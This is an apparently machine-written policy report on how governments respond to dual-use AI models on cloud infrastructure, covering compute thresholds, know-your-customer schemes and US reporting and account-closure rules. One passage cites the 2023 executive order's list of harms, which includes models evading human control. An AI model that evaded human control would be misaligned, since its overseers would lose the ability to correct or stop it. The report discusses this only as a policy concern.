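# What governments do when a powerful dual-use AI model is found on cloud infrastructure

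## Cloud computing, dual-use models and the actions open to a government

Cloud computing means renting processors, storage and connections in another company's data center and using them over a network. Developers of large AI models often get their computing power this way because data centers full of specialised chips are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale. Some of these models are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses but could also give serious help with cyberattacks, weapons or military intelligence. A government that learns of such a model on rented computers has to decide whether to ask questions, impose terms or cut off access, and whether to deal with the company that owns the computers or the company that built the model. Between 2023 and November 2026, the United States proposed or tried most of these options, while the European Union and China chose different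 approaches.

The cloud service at issue is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). NIST's *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes a customer who can run "arbitrary software" on the provider's machines, choosing the operating system and applications, while the provider controls the hardware. This freedom creates the difficulty, because the provider sells computing capacity, and a cluster of chips that trains a language model one month can run scientific simulations the next.

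### Who rents and who uses

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into development and deployment. During development, chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. During deployment, many copies of the finished model answer requests. Either stage can run on rented chips, and in practice there are three arrangements.

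A developer may train a model on rented chips. A start-up, for example, might rent several thousand from a cloud provider for a few months and keep the resulting file of weights. In this arrangement, the developer is both the provider's customer and the "end user" of the chips.

A customer may instead rent chips to run an existing model, perhaps an open-weight one downloaded for free. In this case the end user is whoever runs the model, and the developer may be a company on another continent that does not know they exist.

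The developer can also run the model itself and serve it to the public over the internet, through a chat page or an interface that other companies' programs can call. An issue brief on cloud security from the Atlantic Council (2026) describes these gateways as a layer on top of the rented hardware. The end user is then the person typing the question, who rents no chips and never holds the weights. The cloud provider may not know who that person is, because its customer is the developer.

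A rule against end users from one country could therefore require three very different kinds of checks. Where customers train models, a provider has to check a handful of very large accounts. Where they run ready-made models, the checks extend to much smaller accounts. For a public chatbot, somebody has to establish the nationality of millions of people. Ansari (2026) describes the same difficulty with identity checks in *Beyond Training*: training customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas requests to a served model are numerous and small, and often come from software. The American proposals of 2023 and 2024 mostly concern developers who rent chips, while the orders of June 2026 concern people who use finished models.

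Some developers train large models on their own hardware instead of renting it from a cloud provider. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, so no outside provider held records of the training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, argues that rules should cover such in-house use too, because companies could otherwise avoid them by using their own hardware.

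### Three steps and eight actions

In a comment to the US Commerce Department, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) divided the decision into three steps: noticing that someone is building a large model, judging whether it is dangerous, and choosing what to do.

Each step needs its own evidence. Noticing a model mostly means counting chips and the hours they run. Judging it means testing it, which requires access, and a model halfway through training may not yet have the abilities that would cause concern. The choice of action also depends on conditions outside the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points to how many people want to misuse AI systems, how capable those people are, and how well society could cope with the damage.

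From mildest to strictest, the possible actions are roughly these:

1. Do nothing. Officials learn of the model and leave it alone.
2. Keep records. The provider stores who rented what and for how long, and hands the file over only on a lawful demand, for instance after an incident.
3. Notify the government. The provider or the developer reports a large training run without waiting for anyone to ask.
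4. Test. The developer, a government laboratory or an outside evaluator checks what the model can do.
5. Set conditions. The developer may go ahead if it protects the weights against theft, say, or adds safeguards against misuse.
6. Refuse some users. The provider or the developer turns away people of certain nationalities, companies with certain headquarters or named organisations. The reverse is also possible: only trusted partners get in.
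7. Require a licence. Nobody within the rule's scope proceeds until an official agrees.
8. Stop access. The provider closes the account, or the developer switches the model off.

The order of the last three actions is only approximate, because a licence that officials grant within a week may do less harm than a flat refusal to serve one country, and a licence they never grant is effectively a ban. The amount of information required rises more consistently from one action to the next. Records and notices require little more than a customer's name and bill, testing requires the model itself, and refusing users requires some proof of who they are.

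Providers can also take smaller steps while an investigation runs, such as slowing a customer's access, reducing the number of chips or switching off a single job. Heim and colleagues note that closing an account is easy because providers already do it with ordinary management software. In 2024, however, a provider had to look at a customer's code or data to block one model without interrupting the customer's other work. An order to stop a model may therefore lead the provider to shut down everything the customer is running.

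Rented computing power has a clear advantage for an official considering the stricter actions. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage, which is hard to do with a chip that has already been sold and shipped. But if the developer has copied the model's weights out of the data center, closing the account prevents the next training run there and still leaves the developer with the model.

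### Why governments count operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set one at 10^26.

Heim and Koessler defend using the number of operations in training as a stand-in for risk. They argue that more compute goes with lower loss, meaning fewer errors in prediction, that lower loss tends to go with more ability, and that more ability tends to go with more risk. They concede that none of these correlations is perfect and call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

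Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold. A developer can estimate it before the run starts, and has good reason to because it pays for the chips. An outsider can check it without seeing the model. Because compute tracks cost, a threshold also leaves out universities and small firms. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is a much better measure of risk, but it comes later and takes more work. Heim and Koessler conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and evaluation, and that the evaluation results should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, with a few precautions in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues add that large clusters are detectable, a few companies dominate chipmaking, and it is much easier to deny someone access to chips than to datasets or algorithms.

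The level of the threshold is a compromise between catching many harmless models and missing dangerous ones. The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of each operation and cheaper chips let more companies reach the threshold.

The deeper objection is that the correlations linking compute to risk are weakening. Hooker, as summarised by Ansari, argues that the relation between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute need not mean more risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, partly supports her view. It reports that the link between ability and the compute used in the main training run has weakened, in part because newer models do more of their reasoning while they answer, after training is over. Heim is an author of this study too. The study still treats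 training compute as the best proxy available before deployment, but recommends using it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. A count of operations can plausibly serve this more modest purpose.

### How large is 10^26?

Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Then a training run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

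or about 2.9 million chip-days, at 86,400 seconds to the day. A customer with 30,000 chips needs about 96 days.

The assumed speed fits the H100, a leading AI chip of 2024, working at about 40% of its ordinary, "dense" peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. NVIDIA's product page lists twice that peak, 1,979 × 10^12, for the chip's main version in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. According to an early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the asterisk beside the listed figure means that it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and that the speed is half as high without it.

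Meta's engineers measured 380 to 430 × 10^12 operations a second per H100, or 38 to 43% of peak, on up to 16,384 chips. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16,384 chips would take about 67 days to do this.

Other runs reach a higher or lower share of peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, reports 56% for much smaller runs on H100s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on NVIDIA's newer B300, whose dense peak of 2,250 × 10^12 operations a second is more than twice the H100's. That training ran at a steady 21% of peak, or about 4.7 × 10^14 operations a second on each chip. With 30,000 such chips, the example would still take about 82 days.

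The EU's guidelines give the same sum as a formula, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve. *Thomson* (2026) uses it to declare the training compute of the Thomson models. A cloud provider knows N and L from the bill and H from the specification, but has to measure or guess U. A bill for 30,000 H100s running for 96 days could mean 5 × 10^25 operations at 21% of peak speed or 2.5 × 10^26 at full dense speed. The upper figure doubles if the customer trains in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. An official with only billing data can therefore establish that a customer could have crossed the threshold, but not that it did.

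Still, very few customers come near it. The example uses 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $125 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. They estimated $70 million for 10^26 operations, which at $1.80 an hour implies chips running at over 70% of dense BF16 peak, well above any of the measured rates here.

### What the cloud provider can see

Because cloud providers bill their customers, they already hold names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, as well as records of what hardware each customer requested and how many hours it ran. Heim and colleagues compiled this list from privacy policies and interviews with providers. They found that customers can fake much of the personal information but can hardly alter the usage figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats existing billing records as covering the core of what a regulator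 would need to monitor.

Providers also monitor power consumption, traffic between computers and, in some cases, how hard each chip is working, to keep their machines running properly. They can probably tell from these readings what kind of job is running. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of one NVIDIA H200 chip in five-second samples, across seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training a model from running one and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data.

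These are laboratory results, and the second comes from a single chip. A provider that sorted 10,000 jobs with 97% accuracy would still misclassify 300 of them, and Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

Cloud providers normally cannot tell what a customer's model is for or what it can do, because they do not inspect or keep the customer's code and data. They design their services this way because customers insist on it. A bill for 2.9 million chip-days looks the same whether the model will write advertisements or malicious software. Confidential computing may offer a way around this. It uses a protected area of the chip to let a customer prove one fact, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had yet fully validated it for this use in working data centers.

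Customers who only run a model are even harder to identify. Searching for flaws in software, for example, might take an unusual amount of computing, but probably not enough for a provider to notice, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). A developer can also divide a training run among several providers so that each sees only its own share. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring how fast a customer uses computing power as well as how much it uses in total, which would help detect a developer who moves from one provider to the next. Providers would have to share information to detect one who splits the work into small pieces and runs them simultaneously.

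A cloud provider can do a lot to help a government notice a large model, but very little to help assess it. The government has to go to the developer, or to someone who can test the model, for that assessment.

### The vocabulary of export control

Much of the US government's response relies on export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on dual-use goods and technology. Its basic tool is the licence, which an exporter must obtain from BIS before going ahead. Whether a sale needs one can depend on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. For chips, BIS measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which describes how fast the hardware is but does not account for how long anyone runs it.

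Country Group D:5 lists the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Entity List names individual foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Under BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a company that ships advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a firm headquartered in a D:5 country, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge is not a defence. A licence may also be needed when the chips stay in one country, because a change of end user there can count as a transfer.

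Two more terms matter when the controlled item is a model rather than a chip. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so a company can "export" technology by sharing it with a foreign employee there. BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that a specified export now needs a licence, without first writing a general rule.

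## The 2023 consultation: report first, or restrict by who the developer is

In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) tightened those controls and asked the public about a gap in them. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them in somebody else's data center. One commenter on the 2022 rule had pointed out that Chinese computing jobs could move to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still working out what to do.

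The new rule closed one route by requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud company with a data center outside China. But an American or Indian provider could still rent the same chips to Chinese customers.

BIS therefore asked what to do about customers who use rented computers to develop "large dual-use AI foundation models with potential capabilities of concern". A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. BIS suggested that the number of weights, the training compute or the amount of training data might identify the models of concern. It also asked how providers would recognise such customers, what should happen once they did, and how to limit disruption to providers' business.

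The question's wording combines two concerns, China and dangerous models. The surrounding rule is about China, but the question covers customers from any country. An official concerned about China can decide mostly by who the developer is, but one concerned about dangerous models also has to consider British and American developers.

Some in the industry doubted that BIS needed to act. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, could not see what the rule added to regulations already in force or on the way, and warned that the overlap would probably hurt American companies (SIIA, 2024).

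### What export law could reach

There was also a legal obstacle. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* is a pair of options papers from CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The first, by CNAS (2023), explains that American export controls did not cover cloud computing. BIS regards renting out computing power as a service, but its rules apply to goods, software and technology. It also treats the customer, not the provider, as the exporter.

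That left the controls on "U.S. persons", a category that includes American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. BIS can forbid them to support certain activities abroad. In 2023 these controls covered weapons of mass destruction and advanced chipmaking in China, but not the training of AI models. BIS could arguably have extended them either by barring every user in China from renting a controlled chip or by barring particular organisations, such as those on the Entity List, from renting any chip at all.

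CSET and its partners advised against a country-wide ban. It would apply only where a U.S. person took part in the sale, so a foreign provider could legally avoid it by taking Americans off its China sales team. BIS could punish a provider only by proving afterwards that it had known where the customer was and which chips the customer was using, and providers had no duty to find out. Any control on the cloud would therefore need know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Even a well-enforced ban would leave Chinese developers free to rent larger numbers of weaker chips.

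### CSET's case for notification

In its January 2024 response to BIS, CSET again advised against a ban. It expected little benefit because the new headquarters rule already addressed its main concern, Chinese cloud companies' own data centers abroad. It had also found limited public evidence of developers in China training leading models on other foreign computers. Chinese law requires a security review before certain "important data" leaves the country, and organisations doing military or intelligence work had their own reasons to avoid American computers. But CSET expected demand for foreign computing to grow if the chips available inside China fell further behind.

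It weighed three drawbacks against this small benefit. One was that customers would go elsewhere. Microsoft, Amazon and Google held about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, but an Indian company, Yotta, had ordered 16,000 H100 chips for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000 by March 2025. Such chips could be exported to India without a licence. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 32,000 of them could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days, so a single foreign provider might soon have been able to host a run of that size.

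A ban would also have helped Chinese chip designers. Developers who could not rent American chips would have had to use Chinese ones, and chip companies gain design experience and good software for their products by having many users.

The last drawback of a ban was that it would end the records a Chinese developer leaves when it rents from an American provider. CSET suggested that providers could instead report how much controlled computing power their Chinese customers used, which would help officials judge China's progress. But in early 2024 providers had no general duty to report this, so the government was mostly not receiving the information it would have lost under a ban. The argument therefore supports requiring reports rather than leaving the rules unchanged.

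On the wider question of dangerous models from any developer, CSET thought a compute threshold was imperfect but probably the best way to detect a large model. One weakness was that developers have strong commercial reasons to get the same abilities from less compute.

Deciding whether the model was dangerous looked much harder. CSET imagined a developer who trains a model in several rounds, each above the threshold. The dangerous ability may appear only in the last round, so an official who examines the model after the first may find nothing. Other abilities are discovered only when people use the model, or after long red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. CSET also knew of no standard definition of "capabilities of concern".

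CSET therefore suggested that BIS could avoid the problem by treating all large models alike and deciding by the characteristics of the "end user", here the developer renting the chips. A model from a company headquartered in China might warrant more concern than one from a British company. CSET described this as something BIS "may choose" to do, and its comment shows little enthusiasm for the idea.

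Under CSET's proposal, the provider would first notify BIS about the model. BIS would use the early reports to adjust the threshold and resolve practical problems with providers. Later, BIS might require developers to pass standardised tests, once those tests existed.

### Heim and Egan's case for waiting

Heim and Egan had answered the same question a month earlier. They proposed that providers verify any customer whose computing passed 10^26 operations and refuse service to those on the Entity List. They opposed a country-wide ban for the time being, but thought the government could extend the limits to other customers once a significant dual-use risk appeared.

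Their reason for waiting was that a government can control rented chips more precisely than chips it has let a company sell. The table below is a simplified version of Heim and Egan's comparison of the two.

| What the government wants to control | Chips sold abroad | Chips rented out |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | At the first sale, but not on resale | Yes, if the provider checks its customers well enough |
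| Who uses the chips | The first buyer only | The provider can keep checking identities and refuse access |
| What the chips are used for | No control after the sale | Some, because the provider sees how much computing a customer uses |
| Changes after the deal | None | The provider can reduce or end access at any time |

A few advanced chips in China would make little difference, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into a powerful cluster. Once the chips are exported, US officials cannot get them back. An official who controls sales therefore has to refuse before there is much evidence of harm. If the chips are rented instead, the official can allow their use, monitor it and stop it later.

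The comparison holds only for current chips. In the same consultation, BIS asked about hardware with built-in limits on its use, such as sets of up to 256 AI chips with slow connections to anything outside the set. Customers could use them for small and medium jobs but could not combine thousands of the chips to train a very large model.

The third row of the table is the weakest because the amount of computing indicates a project's size, not the customer's purpose. The last row also needs a qualification, because a developer can leave with the weights once training is over, so waiting is safe only if officials recognise the danger before then. CSET's example of the model trained in rounds shows how easily they might recognise it too late.

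Heim and Egan proposed to solve this by learning from American models. They expected American companies to reach each new generation first, and the 2023 executive order required those companies to give the government their red-teaming results. Officials could use the results to learn what the new generation was capable of and decide when to restrict foreign customers, before those customers caught up. The plan depends on the American lead being long enough for officials to act, and on models of similar size having similar abilities whoever trains them.

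They also argued that the checks would cost little because few customers would need them. A run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take about 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. (This is the same 69 million chip-hours as in the earlier example, at a higher price.) Fewer than a dozen organisations trained models on that scale, and anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider already. Banks, by contrast, have to check every customer, and compliance with financial-crime rules cost financial institutions in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022.

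Below the threshold, Heim and Egan wanted lighter monitoring. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much computing each region had bought. A sudden rise in purchases from China might mean developers were splitting up large runs, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Providers would also have to share information about customers approaching the threshold, in case one of those customers was spreading a large job over several providers.

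### What the provider would have to do

The same two researchers set out a fuller version of the scheme, modeled on banking, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The provider would keep a running count of each customer's computing, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

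The check itself would cover the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who own at least a quarter of it or exercise substantial control. The customer would describe in general terms what the computing was for and name anyone it sublet to. The provider would then compare the answers with a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Warning signs would include:

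- a place on the Entity List or a sanctions list
- owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- large amounts of data moving to or from such a country
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing than today's leading models need

The provider would report matches to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

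Only part of this list concerns nationality. A British start-up with unexplained funding and a very large order would also match the profile, so the profile is a better filter than checking only where a developer is headquartered.

A customer's total computing can overstate what goes into a finished model, because developers make many trial runs. Egan and Heim estimated that the total could be two to four times the finished model's share. A provider that counts everything will therefore flag some customers whose largest model is well below the threshold. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, and thought it might rise if society became better at coping with misuse.

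The history of banking suggests that passing rules would not be enough. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers, who split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring. A developer could do the same by splitting its training among several providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers compare customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names their lists share without revealing the rest. They also thought providers would first need antitrust guidance, because competitors cannot freely exchange customer information.

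In March 2024 Heim and colleagues placed these duties in a wider scheme that gives a cloud provider four roles. They compared the provider to an airline, which must keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes refuse boarding. As a securer, the provider protects customers' weights and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much computing. As a verifier, it checks customers' claims, for instance that a very large bill came from several small models rather than one big one. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off access.

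Heim and colleagues wanted to keep verification and enforcement apart. The government may order a provider to act on intelligence the provider has never seen, and a violation the provider discovers may call for a fine rather than a closed account. But the two roles can also work together. For example, a provider could refuse to release the chips for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. They would have applied the scheme to American customers as well, whereas the cloud provisions of the 2023 executive order covered only foreign ones.

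### Who receives the report

None of this helps much if nobody acts on the report. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, used interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work out what should happen to it. They based their approach on cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

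Their scheme has "finders", a "coordinator" and "defenders". Finders, such as the developer, an outside tester or a government laboratory, discover the dangerous ability. The coordinator is a single office, preferably in government, that sorts the reports and passes on the serious ones. Defenders are the agencies and companies that can limit the damage. For a biological threat, they might include the health department and the firms that make DNA to order. Cloud providers are defenders, not finders, which fits how little they can see of a model's abilities.

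In one imagined case, a developer's own tests partway through training show that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without help. The developer tells the coordinator, which informs CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security and adds safeguards for deployment. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure, and repair them. A year later a hostile state has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

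The model does not have to be banned for this to work, because its dangerous ability makes the repairs possible. But the defenders need a head start. O'Brien and colleagues say that the attackers must either not know about the ability or have no access to a model that has it. In their scenario, the defenders have a full year and are assumed to be able to repair the important weaknesses in that time. In a real case, they might have less time and repair fewer of those weaknesses.

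In mid-2024 the United States had only pieces of such a system. BIS collected the reports that the 2023 order required, but no office was responsible for sorting them and sending them to the right agency. Developers worried that the government would leak their secrets, and testers worried that they might commit a crime by getting a model to produce nuclear secrets.

### Identity or capability

A provider can check a customer's identity before any computing begins, using documents the customer already has for its bank. This is a major practical advantage over testing a model, which no one can do until the model exists.

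But a developer's identity is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Suppose BIS does not restrict CSET's British developer because it is British. Thieves could still copy the model's weights, the company could publish them and let a Chinese military laboratory download the model for free, or it could offer the model to the public and attract criminal users. CSET evidently saw part of the problem, because it ended its comment by suggesting export licences for model weights. Restricting developers by nationality would also burden a Chinese company training a large but harmless model, without making anyone safer.

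Developers can also disguise their identities more easily than large computing bills. A shell company can hide its real owner, which is why Egan and Heim put so much weight on beneficial ownership. Checks that apply only above a computing threshold miss small developers. Egan and Heim conceded that some specialised models, far too small to trigger their scheme, already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

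Deciding by capability would deal with the British developer properly, but in 2024 officials lacked most of what they needed to do it. The 2023 executive order described dual-use models by the harm they might do, such as helping non-experts make weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control. It did not specify how capable a model had to be before the risk became serious. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained, without prompting, that such definitions were too vague. Some tests built for one company's model did not transfer easily to another's, and no public standard specified which tests a developer should run.

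Cloud providers were in an especially bad position to judge what a model could be used for. In 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule that would have required providers to know whether a transaction could produce a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, objected that this expectation did not match what the industry could do (USCBC 2024). CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* recommended an adjustable compute threshold to define a "large" model, but left BIS to work out which models had the "potential capabilities" in question.

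CSET's shortcut was a reasonable response to this shortage of tests, but it was not a substitute for them, and the case for it weakens as testing improves. The two criteria also suit different actions. A provider only needs to know reliably who a customer is to turn away an organisation on the Entity List, while a government needs evidence about the model to make a friendly developer guard its weights or postpone a release.

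### How the predictions fared

CSET was right that Chinese demand could grow. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a June 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Chinese organisations using American clouds to run AI work on chips they could not legally buy. One was Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and accessed A100 and H100 chips through Amazon. The case shows that a customer connected to the Chinese state could still use an American cloud. But a single university is not evidence of large-scale training, so the case does not disprove CSET's judgement that the problem was "likely minimal" in early 2024.

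The proposals for better visibility fared worse. According to the same article, cloud providers in June 2026 still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they knew with the government. CSET had wanted reports instead of a ban, and Heim and Egan had wanted identity checks so that a ban could be delayed. For more than two years the United States had neither the ban nor the checks. This also supports the 2023 options papers' warning that cloud controls would achieve little until providers had to know their customers.

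Heim and Egan were too optimistic about speed. A provider can close an account in minutes, but BIS must first have a rule requiring it to do so, and the legal obstacle from 2023 still had to be removed. BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, almost three years after their comment (CNAS, 2026). They correctly predicted that the US government would restrict more foreigners once it took the risks more seriously. But when it did so in June 2026, it restricted users of finished models, and checks on customers renting chips would not have identified those users.

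The June 2026 executive order, which provides for a classified test and selected early users, partly resembles the procedure that O'Brien and colleagues imagined.

The three drawbacks CSET identified are still forecasts. In May 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) still described limits on cloud access as something American policymakers would "eventually" have to impose if they wanted to keep China away from frontier AI. Until the November rule, there was no general restriction on Chinese customers, so nobody could measure the effects of one.

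## The 2024 proposals: reports on training runs and powers to close accounts

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for American cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It relied on the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions rather than export law, which does not cover rented computing. The rule carried out instructions in two executive orders. Donald Trump's Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 was about hackers who rent American servers, and Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the AI order discussed earlier, was partly about foreigners who train large models on them.

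Trump's order followed the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order addressed the problem that a hacker can rent a server, attack from it and move to another before investigators find out who was paying. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that a first attempt to write rules under the order stalled early in Biden's term after the industry objected.

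BIS therefore wanted every provider to run a "customer identification program". The provider would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, find out who owned or controlled each customer, and verify the identities of foreign customers. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign companies that resold American computing power would have to do the same. A provider with a good program against abuse could ask for an exemption from these checks, but not from reporting on AI training.

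The rule then added two separate powers, one to learn about training runs and one to close accounts.

### Reports on foreign training runs

A provider would have to tell BIS about any transaction that might let a foreign customer train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". It would have 15 days from the transaction, or from the day it learned of the transaction, to report it. Being aware that such a transaction was highly probable would count as knowledge, and a provider could not escape the duty by avoiding the facts.

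The report had two parts. The first identified the customer and its ultimate owner, using much the same details as the identity check. The second described the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- training practices, including the type of chip
- how the customer protected the model's weights
- any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code

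BIS gave examples that went well beyond ordinary rental. An American company that invested in a foreign start-up, paying partly in cloud credits, would have to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would spend them on such a model. If an American company was training a model for a foreign client and discovered halfway through that the model was more capable than planned, the deal would become reportable at that point. This partly solves CSET's problem of the model that becomes dangerous only in its last round of training, but only where the reporting company can see the results, which a provider that merely rents out the chips usually cannot.

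Foreign resellers had to send their reports to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider had to forward them to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller did not comply and did not correct the problem, the provider had to suspend the reseller's service. The rule did not cover foreign providers or the foreign subsidiaries of American ones.

The proposal did not specify how large a model had to be to count as "large". BIS would publish the technical conditions later, in binding interpretive rules, and revise them as the technology changed. BIS suggested that one condition might be the amount of compute used in pre-training, the main training run. The definition also listed kinds of harm, including finding software vulnerabilities, flooding websites with traffic and spreading disinformation. But any model that met the published conditions would count automatically, so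 in practice a provider would have checked the conditions rather than the list.

Once BIS had the report, it could ask for more information about risks to national security. The reporting section gave BIS no power to stop the training run.

### When the government could close an account

The power to block a customer came from Trump's order and was in a separate section on "special measures". Under the two measures, the Secretary of Commerce could forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for a particular foreign person, or for any foreign person located in a particular country. In either case the Secretary could impose conditions instead of a ban.

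To act against a person, the Secretary needed reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of renting American computing power for malicious cyber activity, or of offering it to others who used it that way. The Secretary had to consider how far the person's services also had legitimate business uses and whether a milder measure would be enough. Acting against a country required a "significant number" of such people there. The factors for a country were evidence that hackers had obtained American services there, how much malicious activity came from there, and whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and cooperated in practice.

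The Secretary also had to weigh the harm a measure would do to American providers and legitimate business, and its effects on supply chains, criminal investigations and foreign policy. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

None of these factors is a feature of a model. BIS defined malicious cyber activity as unauthorised activity that seeks to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. If a foreign laboratory with no history of hacking trained a model that was extremely good at finding software flaws, the provider would have to report the run, but the report alone would not give the Secretary grounds to close the account. A gang that used rented servers to steal passwords could lose its accounts even if it used no AI. The hard case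 is a hacking group that rents chips to train a model for its own attacks. The Secretary could argue that the group was renting them "for use in" malicious activity, but that argument would depend on the group's conduct and intentions.

A training run could lead to government action by one indirect route. BIS could assess a provider's compliance if the provider's services were likely to help a foreigner train a model of concern. It could then recommend changes, or open a review of the transaction under the Commerce Department's existing powers over foreign technology deals. If the provider ignored the recommendations, BIS would count that as a risk in later assessments. So the report could set off an investigation, but closing the account would need a further legal step.

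The proposed rule was inconsistent about when a special measure would take effect. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that this would happen 30 days after publication. The regulation, which providers would have had to obey, imposed the measure at once but gave them at least 180 days before they had to act on it. A measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

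The difference between a 30-day and a 180-day delay matters for a training run. Suppose a customer with a record of hacking signs a contract and starts training the same day. The provider reports on day 15, and the Secretary publishes a decision that afternoon, which is implausibly fast. With a 30-day delay, the provider cuts the customer off on day 45. With a 180-day delay, it can wait until day 195, long after the 96-day run in the earlier example would have finished. Both delays are too long to stop a hacker who changes servers every few days, unless the measure also covers the next account.

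### The September proposal for American developers

The January proposal covered only foreign customers. In September 2024, BIS proposed a second rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required "U.S. persons" to report on themselves, whether they rented or owned their chips. The rule would have covered developers such as Meta that train on their own hardware.

This time BIS set numerical thresholds. A company would have to notify BIS each quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have to notify BIS if it acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast enough connections between its machines. That is about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit speed, or half as many at 8-bit speed. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example fall well below the cluster threshold,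 but could still reach the training-run threshold in about three months.

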